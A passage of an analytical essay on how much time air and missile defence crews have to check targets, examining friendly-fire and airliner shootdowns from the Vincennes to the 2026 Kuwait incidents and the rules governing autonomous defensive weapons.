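A headquarters can also test whether its reviewers are still checking. If the share of proposed targets they reject falls from one in 20 to one in 500, the software may have become much better, or the reviewers may have stopped looking. To help tell which, supervisors could add a few known mistakes to the list, such as a clinic labelled as a barracks, and count how many the reviewers catch. They would have to make sure that the software could never pass one of these test targets to an aircraft.

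## How many seconds does air and missile defence leave for a check?

When a cruise missile comes over the horizon, a warship's crew may have less than a minute to decide whether to fire at it, or about nine seconds if the missile is supersonic. Nobody can review a file in that time, even for a single target. But several crews who shot down airliners or friendly jets by mistake had longer than this, and wrong information and the expectation of an attack often contributed more to these mistakes than lack of time.

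### The time budget for a ship

A missile that skims the waves stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is close. The distance in kilometres at which a radar can first see it depends on the height of the radar, *h*₁, and of the missile, *h*₂, both in metres:

*R* = 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

For a radar 16 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres, the radar horizon is 4.12 × (4 + 2.24), or about 25.7 km.

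The crew cannot use all of that distance. Assume that they must destroy the missile at least 5 km away, and that their own interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second, so it needs five seconds to get there. Assume also that the crew and their equipment need ten seconds to form a track, which is a steady record of the object's position and speed, and to respond. If the missile flies at speed *v*, the time left for deciding is

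*T* = (25.7 km − 5 km)/*v* − 5 s − 10 s

| Speed of the missile | Time to fly from 25.7 km to 5 km | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound | 69 s | 54 s |
| 850 m/s, about two and a half times the speed of sound | 24 s | 9 s |

A captain may also want room for a second shot in case the first misses. If the first interception has to happen at 10 km instead of 5, the 54 seconds shrink to 32. Against the faster missile, the crew would have to fire more than a second before their track was ready.

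Airborne radar can give a ship much more warning. From an aircraft at 8,000 metres, the horizon for the same missile is nearly 380 km away. The radar may not detect something so small at that range, but even detection at 100 km would give the ship about five minutes against the slower missile and 97 seconds against the faster one. The ship gets this warning only if the aircraft is in the right place, its radar is working and its data reach the ship.

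A ballistic missile climbs far above the horizon, so a suitable radar can detect it early. A missile with a range of 1,000 km flies for about seven and a half minutes and rises to 250 km, on a calculation that ignores air resistance and the Earth's curve. No airliner flies like that, so once a radar has a good track, the crew mostly have to work out where the missile will land and whether to use an interceptor on it. They still have to act quickly at the end, because the missile comes down at about 3 km per second.

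### Which checks fit into 54 seconds, or nine?

Four checks are quick enough to consider. The times here are assumptions for a practised crew.

| Check | Time | With 54 seconds | With nine seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFF query | 2 s | Fits | Fits |
| Look at speed, height and heading | 3 s | Fits | Fits |
| Question to a colleague | 5 s | Fits | Fits only if someone else does another check meanwhile |
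| Radio warning, with time to answer or turn away | 30 s | Fits once | Does not fit |

One after another, the four take 40 seconds. Against the slower missile that leaves 14 for the captain to decide.

An IFF reply in the right code is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply proves little. The aircraft may be hostile, its transponder (the radio that answers the query) may have failed, or the ship's equipment may be broken. Silence after a radio warning is also ambiguous, because neither a missile nor a pilot listening to another frequency can answer.

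The flight path is often better evidence. Something approaching at 850 metres per second, five metres above the sea, is almost certainly a missile, so the threat that leaves the least time is also the easiest to identify. Slower objects are harder to identify, because a fast jet can match the speed of a slow cruise missile. However, aircraft usually fly higher, and the ship's radar could detect an airliner at 4,000 metres from about 277 km away if nothing else limited its range. A crew tracking an airliner therefore tends to have minutes. If they mistake an aircraft for a missile, they also underestimate how much time they have, and may hurry when they don't need to.

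Checking with a colleague is useful if the colleague is looking at something different. Asking "Is it climbing or descending on your screen?" can uncover a mistake, but a colleague who is asked "Do you agree that it's hostile?" may only repeat what they have just heard.

Since the crew can't wait for a lawyer, the rules of engagement have to cover the legal questions beforehand, such as what counts as a sign of hostile intent, which warnings a crew must give and who may order fire. Militaries often revise these rules in response to the last disaster. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate *Stark* with missiles and killed 37 sailors. The ship never fired. The United States then revised its rules for the Persian Gulf to stress that captains did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. It also warned airlines that aircraft which ignored calls from its ships could be at risk.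 In July 1988 another American captain had to apply the new rules.

### USS *Vincennes* and Iran Air flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the airliner had taken off from an airfield that military aircraft also used. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs what happened from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

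| Time since detection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 min | Radar detects the airliner 47 nautical miles (87 km) away |
| About 2–3 min | The crew begin radio warnings, first on the military distress frequency and then on the international one |
| About 3 min | An operator reads a military IFF code, and the crew label the aircraft an F-14 fighter |
| About 4 min | The captain tells his superior that he will fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turns away. The superior agrees but tells him to warn it first |
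| About 5 min | The aircraft passes 20 nautical miles, and the captain holds fire |
| 7 min 5 s | The captain decides to fire |

General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, calculated that the captain learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he decided, and that his real decision took less than one minute. The crew still had time to warn the aircraft repeatedly, and the captain had time to consult his superior. The captain also delayed because his ship had picked up no radar signals that would fit an attacking fighter. Consulting his superior was quick but added little evidence, because the captain had already reported the aircraft as an F-14.

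#### Two wrong readings

That label probably came from the wrong aircraft. The ship's IFF equipment queried aircraft at a distance chosen by the operator, who had set it to the area of the airfield. The setting did not follow the airliner unless he moved it by hand. The weather was carrying signals unusually far that day, so he may have picked up the reply of a military aircraft on the ground. The airliner was sending a civilian code.

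The second error came in the last half-minute. A petty officer called out that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards the ship, although the tapes show that it climbed all the way. The officer who advised the captain on air defence passed this on without checking it. Crist noted that a quick look at the console directly in front of this officer would have shown the altitude increasing. The large screens the captain was using could not show altitude as it changed.

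A navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, meaning that people who are sure what is happening may reject information that doesn't fit. Intelligence had warned of an attack over the holiday weekend, and F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas. One officer suggested that the approaching plane might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody pursued the idea. The ships had received a schedule that included the flight five days earlier, but the plane left 27 minutes late.

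#### Did the false altitude decide it?

Crist thought that the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive. He pointed out that a climbing aircraft could still have attacked, and that even without the F-14 label the crew would have treated the contact as "unidentified assumed hostile".

Crist has the better case on the altitude. The captain had already held fire at 20 miles because one expected sign of an attack was missing, so he was still responding to evidence. A correct report that the aircraft was climbing through 12,000 feet might have persuaded him to hold fire again. Crowe's point about the label is stronger, because a crew who assume an unknown aircraft is hostile need somebody to prove otherwise in time.

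Given what the captain believed, waiting was dangerous. An F-14 with ordinary bombs would have had to come within two nautical miles, which was more than a minute away at the airliner's speed. But some Iranian aircraft carried missiles with a range of up to 13 miles, and intelligence indicated that Iran was trying to arm others. He needed somebody to spend a few seconds looking at a number that was already on a screen.

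More radio calls might not have helped, and warnings carry their own risk in crowded airspace. Less than a month earlier, another American ship in the Gulf had challenged a British Airways airliner landing at Dubai. The crew answered, turned as instructed and nearly collided with another civilian aircraft.

Crist sent the air-defence officer a letter of censure, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn. Crowe concluded that the captain had acted reasonably under the circumstances. He also noted that the *Vincennes*'s advanced combat system, Aegis, had collected accurate data but could not give the captain more time to decide.

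### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing all three men on board. In March they hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait with a crew of two, and in April they hit a US Navy F/A-18 with one pilot. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* reports that the Tornado's transponder had failed to identify it, and that the Patriot crew apparently lacked enough training and a necessary piece of equipment.

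The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the crew had about one minute to decide. The Patriot system had classed the descending Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, which made it look like a threat to the battery itself. An IFF query got no answer. The battery was still waiting for some of its communications equipment, so the crew could not see the wider picture of friendly aircraft that a headquarters would have had.

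More time would probably have saved the Tornado. The board thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The crew would not have needed to make any other check. But they had learned to react quickly and to trust the system, and if the object had been a real missile, a long delay could have killed them.

In the Navy case, US Central Command found that the Patriot had again mistaken a jet for an incoming missile. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's performance in 2005 and criticised its poor IFF, the lack of a shared air picture and its largely automatic operation. A longer pause would have helped less with the first two problems than with the third. If the IFF equipment doesn't work, a crew learns nothing by waiting another minute for a reply.

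### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

On 8 January 2020 a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard shot down a Ukrainian airliner minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at US forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected a counterattack, but it had left the airport open.

The best-known figure for the time available in this case comes from Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guard's aerospace force. He said that the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors and had ten seconds to decide. Hajizadeh led the force that fired, so his account is weaker evidence than the tapes from the *Vincennes*.

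According to the final report of Iran's civil aviation authority, published in 2021, the crew had moved their missile launcher and failed to realign its radar, so an aircraft climbing away from the airport seemed to be approaching from another direction. The operator reported a target, but the message did not reach the command centre. He fired without an answer, which the procedures did not allow. A Canadian government team, also reporting in 2021, found no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown. It held Iran's authorities responsible, and criticised them for leaving the airspace open and for gaps in their explanation.

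If the Iranian account of the radar is right, the crew would still have seen the same false direction if they had watched the screen for another ten seconds. They could have corrected the error hours earlier, when they moved the launcher and were not in a hurry. Calling someone who had the airport's list of departures might also have worked, but the link was down. The unit already had a sound rule for that situation, which was not to fire if it got no answer.

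The unit launched a second missile about half a minute after the first. The operator reportedly had ten seconds to decide on the first launch, so at least the second launch did not depend on that limit.

### USS *Gettysburg*

The cruiser *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts in the Red Sea. Late on 21 December 2024 GMT (22 December local time), it fired at two American F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier. Its crew mistook the jets for cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The first interceptor destroyed one jet after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

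#### Faults the watch did not know about

The ship had had trouble for weeks with IFF and Link 16, the data network American ships and aircraft use to share their positions. Air Force Times, which describes the 152-page investigation, reports that Link 16 was down that evening from about six until just after nine. According to The Washington Times (2025), the watch changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators did not know that IFF was faulty. The jets appeared as unknown contacts. Some of the crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed.

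Other sources of information were also weak. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and that the airborne warning aircraft overhead had radar problems. Airborne radar is the one aid that can extend the time for a check from seconds to minutes. The *Gettysburg* had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group.

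The investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and the data link were working. The absence of a friendly reply is at least some evidence that an aircraft is hostile if the system works, but none if it is broken. An operator who knew of the fault could have asked the carrier which aircraft were still in the air and had an answer within seconds.

#### Nearly five minutes without an order to stop

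The ship fired its two missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. The carrier group's staff got their first sign of trouble from their lawyer, who noticed at 11:25 that a supposed cruise missile was showing as friendly. Then somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes after the first report, the officer running the staff's watch gave no order to hold or cease fire. TWZ reports that calls to cease fire did go out, but that people ignored or did not hear them.

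A lawyer has no time to give legal advice in an engagement like this, but this one was also watching a screen and saw what others had missed. As at Kunduz, nobody had to be certain to order a pause. A pause would have carried more risk here than at Kunduz, because the Houthis had been firing missiles at the group that night, but the staff could have limited it to the contacts in doubt.

#### The verdict

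The investigators concluded that people across the carrier group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They also found that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot. These findings make it hard to blame a lack of time, but the public version of the report is heavily redacted and doesn't show how many seconds the captain had before the first shot.

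The investigators were hardest on the captain, calling his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" (Breaking Defense, *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*, 2025). He had a poor grasp of the situation, and his team could not help him regain it. The Navy's own summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), puts more weight on the lack of joint training and of "forceful backup", which means subordinates speaking up firmly when they think a superior is wrong.

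The captain, Justin Hodges, left the ship five weeks later. *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025) reports that he had finished his tour. U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) records that he had taken command in February 2023, and The Washington Times calls this a standard two-year tour. Some news outlets wrote that the Navy "relieved" him, which can suggest that he was fired, but the Navy also uses the word for a routine change of command. The Navy says it has disciplined people over the shootdown but won't say whom or how.

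The Navy later found that the IFF fault affected ships across the fleet. By December 2025 it had spent more than $55 million correcting this and other faults in the Aegis system.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

At about seven in the morning on 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" and says Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time. As of early December 2026, no investigation appears to have published findings.

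Most of the facts that would show how much time there was for a check are unconfirmed. Unnamed sources told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter of shooting down the jets, rather than a missile battery on the ground. It isn't clear whether the American jets had their IFF switched on. Binnie (2026) notes in *Iran conflict 2026* that a report that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down all three is uncorroborated. In June, men who said they were Iranian pilots claimed on state television that their low-level raid on a US base had confused the Kuwaitis, but they had an obvious reason to take credit.

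*Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (The Aviationist, 2026) describes an online video, not authenticated at the time, that seems to show the Kuwaiti jet close enough for its pilot to recognise the target by eye. If the video is genuine, the pilot may have had time for a check that no ship or missile battery could make. A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots normally send an IFF query and, if they get no friendly reply, look at the aircraft. The former pilot added that a missing reply is no reason to fire at someone who is simply flying along. Kuwaiti forces were on edge because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in the country the day before. Until an investigation reports, we can only guess whether the Kuwaiti pilot saw anything useful, or whether expectation overrode what he could see.

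It happened again on 4 December 2026, when a US aircraft fired on an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, shortly after Iran had launched drones and missiles at ships and US forces. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that the pilot ejected safely and that the investigation is still open. *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) counts at least four American fighters, including this one, lost to their own side or its allies in this war.

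### Would more seconds have helped?

| Case | Known time | False information or belief | What might have corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | 7 min 5 s in all, under 1 min at the end | F-14; descending | Reading the altitude from the console |
| Tornado, 2003 | About 1 min | Missile aimed at the battery | Watching its path for longer |
| Flight 752 | 10 s, by the Guard's account | Wrong direction of approach | Realigning the radar beforehand |
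| *Gettysburg* | Enough, according to the investigators | All jets had landed; IFF was working | Asking the carrier which jets were still out |
| F-15Es, Kuwait | Unknown | Unknown | Perhaps looking at the aircraft |

Extra seconds would most clearly have helped in the Tornado case. In the other cases, they would have helped only if somebody had used them to look at different evidence.

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how expectation and false information work together, and how a crew's estimate should change. Suppose a hostile aircraft never answers a radio warning, and an airliner fails to answer half the time. Suppose also that 80% of hostile aircraft descend as they approach, compared with 5% of airliners that have just taken off.

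| Chance of an attacker at the start | After no answer to the radio | If it is then reported descending | If it is then reported climbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 78% | 4% |
| 50% | 67% | 97% | 30% |

If a crew start out believing there is a 10% chance that the aircraft is hostile, their conclusion depends on the altitude report, and a false one would make them think the aircraft is probably an attacker. If they start at 50%, perhaps because they have heard warnings of an attack all week, even a correct report leaves a 30% chance that the aircraft is hostile, and some captains would fire at that. The crew's expectations didn't necessarily decide the outcome before the last report arrived, but they determined how strong the correct evidence would have had to be to stop them from firing.

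A crew can be right to expect an attack. The *Vincennes* was in a battle, and the Houthis had fired at the *Gettysburg*'s group. These cases are a one-sided sample, because nobody holds a long public inquiry when a crew correctly destroys a missile. Holding fire can also be deadly, as when the *Stark* lost 37 sailors without firing.

Some improvements avoid that trade-off because they take none of the crew's time. After the *Vincennes* shootdown, Admiral Crowe recommended studying a way to show on the large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. A captain could then see this without asking. On the *Gettysburg*, a notice that IFF was unreliable, displayed beside each unknown contact, could have stopped the new watch from treating the missing replies as evidence.

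## Can a weapon working at machine speed do anything besides obey preset limits?

A crew can do little about a supersonic missile in nine seconds, so armed forces let some defences fire without human approval at anything that meets conditions people set beforehand. People can also program a weapon to check again, launch a decoy or return the decision to its operator when the evidence is poor. Critics say these steps are only more preset limits. Supporters reply that a weapon gives a graded response if it treats a doubtful object differently from a clearly identified one.

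### Limits on what the weapon may fire at

Aegis, the combat system of the *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg*, connects a ship's radars and missiles. Before a battle, the crew enter rules that combine conditions such as distance, speed, height, direction and IFF. Depending on the mode, Aegis alerts the crew to an object that meets a rule, prepares a shot for them to approve, or fires by itself.

Patriot, which defends places on land, uses the way objects fly to sort them into types such as aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its crew can set it to fire only with their consent or to fire unless they stop it. Phalanx, a ship's last defence, is a rapid-firing gun with its own radar. In automatic mode, it fires at anything approaching fast enough on a path that could hit the ship, without its own identification friend or foe (IFF) check.

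Summers (2026) notes in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that automated air defences complete engagements on their own only within narrow limits that a human has set in advance. For example, a crew expecting missiles from the north might set the limits below. The weapon would then fire automatically only at an object that meets all of them.

| Limit | Example setting | What it protects | How it can fail |
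|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Within 25 km of the ship | Distant traffic | The ship sails towards an air route, and the circle moves with it |
| Height | Below 30 m | Airliners | A missile dives from above |
| Speed | Above 250 m/s | Helicopters | A slow drone attacks |
| Direction | From the north | Friendly jets returning from the south | A missile flies round and attacks from the south |
| Target type | Classed as a missile, with no friendly IFF reply | Friendly aircraft | The software is wrong and a transponder has failed |
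| Time | 22:00 to 22:30 | Jets due back at 23:00 | A jet returns early |

An airliner at 4,000 metres is safe under these settings even if its transponder fails and the software classes it as a missile, because it is above the height limit. But a diving missile is also above the limit, so the crew would have to deal with it some other way. If they remove the height limit, the airliner's safety depends on the remaining limits. Speed gives it little margin, since an airliner can cruise at nearly 250 metres per second.

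Preset limits matter more in an autonomous weapon than in software that only recommends targets. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that a false identification by an autonomous weapon can kill immediately, while the same mistake by a decision-support system does harm only if a person acts on it.

### Consent, veto and switching off

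An operator can have three kinds of control. With consent, the weapon doesn't fire until somebody agrees. With a veto, it fires unless somebody stops it. The operator may also be able to switch it off, but then it won't fire at anything, including real missiles. Consent and veto may involve the same screen and button, but if the operator is distracted, consent leaves the ship undefended and a veto lets the weapon fire.

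The choice between them doesn't always depend on the technology. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which the company has marketed as able to carry out a whole mission under an operator's supervision. In a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said the operator still had to approve each attack.

With Phalanx, an operator may not have time to consent to an attack or veto it. Suppose the gun opens fire when a missile is 1.5 km away. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second then reaches the ship in five seconds, and one travelling at 850 metres per second in less than two. If an operator takes four seconds to notice the missile, judge it and press a button, consent comes one second before the slower missile hits and after the faster one has hit. A veto takes just as long, and by then the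 gun has been firing for most or all of the engagement. The useful decision is whether to put the gun in automatic mode, which the crew can make before any missile appears.

Longer engagements give an operator more time to veto, unless many objects arrive together. An operator facing eight objects in 20 seconds has two and a half seconds for each.

### The US directive and the Red Cross limits

The United States calls a weapon "operator-supervised" if it can select and engage targets by itself while an operator watches and can intervene. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) normally requires approval of an autonomous weapon from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before forces receive it.

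The Directive waives this review for operator-supervised weapons that protect staffed bases, or ships, aircraft and vehicles with people on board, against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack sends more missiles at once than the defenders can handle one by one. A similar waiver covers defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations. Both apply only to weapons meant to hit objects, not people. That condition is about intended use, so it doesn't protect a pilot whose jet the software has misclassified as a missile.

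The weapons that leave an operator the least time therefore get the lightest approval. This has some justification, since a delay in firing may kill people on the ship, and local defence is a narrower task than hunting for targets. The waiver leaves the rest of the Directive in force, including its requirements for realistic testing, clear information about the system's status and clear procedures for turning functions off.

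Under one of those remaining rules, a weapon must complete an engagement within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. US policy thus already provides for two responses besides firing, although with nine seconds left, only ending the engagement is sure to fit in the time available.

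The Directive also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't define what level is appropriate. According to Just Security, the factors that determine this include the time available, the weapon's function, its surroundings and the ways it might fail. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a department official told NOTUS that a human operator has always been "in the loop" under the Directive. That is accurate only if "in the loop" includes someone who watches and can override the weapon, because an operator-supervised weapon doesn't need consent for each shot.

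In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the Directive within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews. As of early December, the January 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

A Senate committee has approved a draft defence bill with more specific requirements, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Autonomous weapons would need a way for people to intervene or end an engagement, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of how they selected targets. The draft would also set up a register of failures and near misses. The register could be especially useful for preset limits, because a near miss can show that a limit is too wide before the weapon kills anyone. But the office that would have to check the weapons faces a proposed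 budget cut of two thirds.

The limits in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* concern where and against what a weapon may operate. The Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to restrict the others in these ways:

- **Targets:** for example, only objects that are military by nature. A missile qualifies, while a house that fighters are using does not.
- **Area, duration and scale:** enough of a limit on each for a person to exercise judgement about a specific attack.
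- **Situations:** for example, only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- **Supervision:** a person must be able to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

The Directive requires a weapon to stay within the area and time its commander intended. The Red Cross would also limit the area and time a commander may choose. A commander who switched on an automatic defence over a whole coast for a month could meet this requirement of the Directive if the weapon stayed within those bounds, but would almost certainly exceed the Red Cross limits.

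The ICRC believes that its proposals match current military practice. A ship that turns on Phalanx for half an hour in the open ocean probably complies with them, apart from the problem of intervening within two seconds. The proposals are harder to apply in the Persian Gulf, because airliners cross it all day. If the presence of civilians in the region ruled out automatic fire, ships could not use it in some of the places where missile attacks are most likely. It would be better to read the proposals as ruling out automatic fire only when civilians are within the weapon's limits. If the ceiling is 30 metres, an airliner overhead is outside those limits, but a rescue helicopter flying below the ceiling is protected only by the other limits.

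### What fits into a few seconds

The simplest response is to hold fire until the latest decision time. This requires a steady track and a good estimate of when the interceptor has to leave. With the slower missile in the earlier example, the crew had 54 seconds to decide if they wanted time for one shot, or 32 if they wanted time for a second. Waiting until the 54th second gives up the second shot. If each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting, the chance of stopping the missile falls from 91% to 70%. A crew cannot hold fire if the missile first appears after the latest decision time, and waiting is risky if the missile may speed up on its final approach.

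During that wait, the system can check the object with another sensor. An infrared camera may show the shape of an aircraft, or another ship's radar may show that the object is climbing. The second sensor has to detect the same object, and it shouldn't depend on the first one's data. The check may fail if cloud blocks the camera, the object is below the other ship's horizon, or the data network is down, as it had been on the *Gettysburg* earlier that evening. If both sensors are already tracking the object, a computer can compare their data in a fraction of a second, so this check can fit even into nine seconds.

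Jamming and decoys are attractive because using them on the wrong object seldom kills anyone. The Directive also treats them as less risky, waiving the senior review for autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects. They can also help identify an object. If it turns to follow a decoy, it is probably a missile, because an airliner would fly on.

A decoy works only on a missile whose seeker it can fool. A ballistic missile falling towards fixed coordinates will stay on course, and a base can't move away from the decoy as a ship can. Some missiles home in on jamming, and jamming satellite navigation can disrupt airliners. Decoys can also confuse friendly weapons. By the usual account, during the 1991 Gulf War the battleship *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that shows up on radar, to distract an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx gun on the frigate *Jarrett*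 was in an automatic mode and fired at the chaff, and several rounds hit the *Missouri*.

If a crew can call off an interceptor, they can keep checking after they fire. Some interceptors accept a command to destroy themselves, and others lose their guidance if the ship stops pointing a radar at the target. Suppose an interceptor takes 30 seconds to reach an object 30 km away and the crew can call it off during the first 25. They gain 25 seconds to look at the object or get a radio answer, but they use up an interceptor. If the object is 5 km away, the flight lasts five seconds and the crew gains almost no time. Rounds from a gun can't be called back. A late command also does not always prevent harm, since a pilot who sees a missile coming may eject before it turns away, just as the crew of the first *Gettysburg* jet ejected before the missile hit.

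A weapon can also go back to requiring human consent when its identification systems fail. It needs a way to detect the failure, such as a regular test query to an aircraft known to be friendly. It also needs an operator who is free and has several seconds to decide, so this won't work against the supersonic missile or in the middle of a large attack. The operator must also have other information to use. On the *Gettysburg*, people made the decision, but they believed that IFF was working. An operator who gets the same unreliable data as the computer, without a warning, may make the same mistake.

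### Is this a graded response or more rules?

A force could combine several of these responses in a policy like the one below. The percentages and times are invented, and "time left" means the time until the latest decision time.

| Estimated chance that the object is a missile | More than 15 s left | 5 to 15 s left | Less than 5 s left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | Fire | Fire | Fire |
| 50% to 95% | Use a second sensor and a decoy | Ask the operator for consent | Fire |
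| Below 50% | Keep tracking | Use a second sensor | Hold fire |

Suppose an object appears with 40 seconds left and the software puts the chance that it is a missile at 80%. A second sensor then indicates that it is an aircraft, and the estimate falls to 20%, so the weapon doesn't fire. A simpler weapon, set to fire at anything above 50%, would have fired immediately.

Critics would say, correctly, that the weapon made no judgement in this example. Somebody wrote the table months earlier, and the software looked up a box in it. The box for a 50% to 95% chance with less than five seconds left shows why this matters. Whoever filled it in decided that a ship should shoot down something that might well be an aircraft rather than risk a hit. Nobody on the ship made that decision about this particular aircraft. In *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, the ICRC raises a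 similar concern about autonomous weapons in general, because the user doesn't choose or even know the specific target, or exactly when and where the weapon will strike.

Supporters can answer that people follow rules too. A sentry ordered to challenge a stranger twice before firing didn't write that order, but most people would say the sentry gave a warning. A response is graded if new evidence can change it before the shot. Both the table and the simple 50% rule were fixed in advance, but the table allows such changes and the 50% rule mostly doesn't, which determines whether the aircraft in the example survives.

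The comparison with the sentry fails when something happens that the people who wrote the orders didn't foresee. A sentry may see that the stranger is a lost child and ignore the orders, but the table has no entry for a lost child. It allows for more or less doubt about whether an object is a missile, but not for other considerations, such as whether the aircraft that took off an hour ago should be back by now. So the critics are right that responsibility stays with the people who wrote the policy and those who switched the weapon on, and the supporters are right that a well-written policy can stop some mistaken shots.

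Supporters of grading tend to overlook that every extra box makes the weapon's behaviour harder to foresee. An operator can remember "below 30 metres and faster than 250", but in the middle of a battle may not know which of nine boxes applies. The ICRC (2026) wants to prohibit weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. With training, operators could probably manage nine boxes, but they might not manage a policy with thousands, or one that the software rewrites as it learns.

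Draft text from a UN expert group (CCW GGE LAWS, 2025) would have states ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during use. Under this rule, a weapon could move between the boxes as the evidence changes, but it could not lower the 95% threshold by itself after a near miss.

Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that human input at an earlier stage can't replace control during use, so weapons may have to work at human speed. This argument is strong for attacks, where the attacker can usually slow down. But a ship with nine seconds to stop a missile might not be able to fire at all if its weapons had to work at human speed.

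### A mass attack and a friendly jet

Suppose 16 of the slower missiles cross the horizon together, and the ship can launch one interceptor every three seconds. If the ship starts at once, it launches the sixteenth after 45 seconds, within the 54 available. If it holds all fire for 15 seconds to check what is coming, it has time for only 14 launches and can't launch an interceptor at the other two missiles.

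The graded policy doesn't have to hold all fire. If 12 of the objects are clearly missiles and four are doubtful, the ship can fire at the 12 first, which takes until the 33rd second. It can leave the doubtful four until the 36th to 45th seconds, when sensors have had at least 36 seconds to observe them. The defence is no slower than before because doubt changes the order of the shots. This should work whenever only a few objects are doubtful and those few aren't the closest.

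It fails if jamming makes all 16 look doubtful, because no order is better than another and the ship has to start firing. It also fails against the supersonic missile. The ship can launch at most four interceptors in nine seconds, and a three-second pause reduces that to three. In both cases the critics' description is nearly complete, because the outcome depends almost entirely on what people decided beforehand.

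The UN draft would have states restrict the number of engagements a weapon can undertake autonomously. A limit that is safe when attacks are small can be deadly in the mass attack the weapon is there to stop. With a limit of ten, the ship's defence would stop with six missiles still coming, unless somebody had time to renew the limit.

Whether the graded policy protects a friendly jet depends on how well the system estimates its own uncertainty. If a jet returns with a dead transponder and the software treats the missing IFF reply as strong evidence of a missile, it may estimate a 97% chance that the jet is one, and the graded policy fires as fast as the simple one. If the software has a record that IFF is unreliable that night, it should give the missing reply little weight. Its estimate might then be 60%, and the system would check the second sensor before firing. A rule that used the full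 minute available might also have saved the Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003.

Grading a weapon's response by the confidence of its target identification therefore does little to prevent errors made with high confidence. It is worth doing to reduce errors made with low confidence, but a force that wants to protect its own aircraft should put at least as much effort into detecting faults in IFF and data links.

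### Could an attacker exploit the hesitation?

If a defence system delays firing at objects it cannot clearly identify, an enemy who knows this has a reason to make its missiles hard to identify. The missiles could fly higher and more slowly, like aircraft, or approach among real aircraft.

This objection is serious against a defence that hesitates without limit, but weaker against one that waits only until the latest decision time and then follows a default. In the table above, the defence still fires at a missile that looks only 60% like one when fewer than five seconds remain. The enemy gains only a delay, though the ship may lose its second shot as a result.

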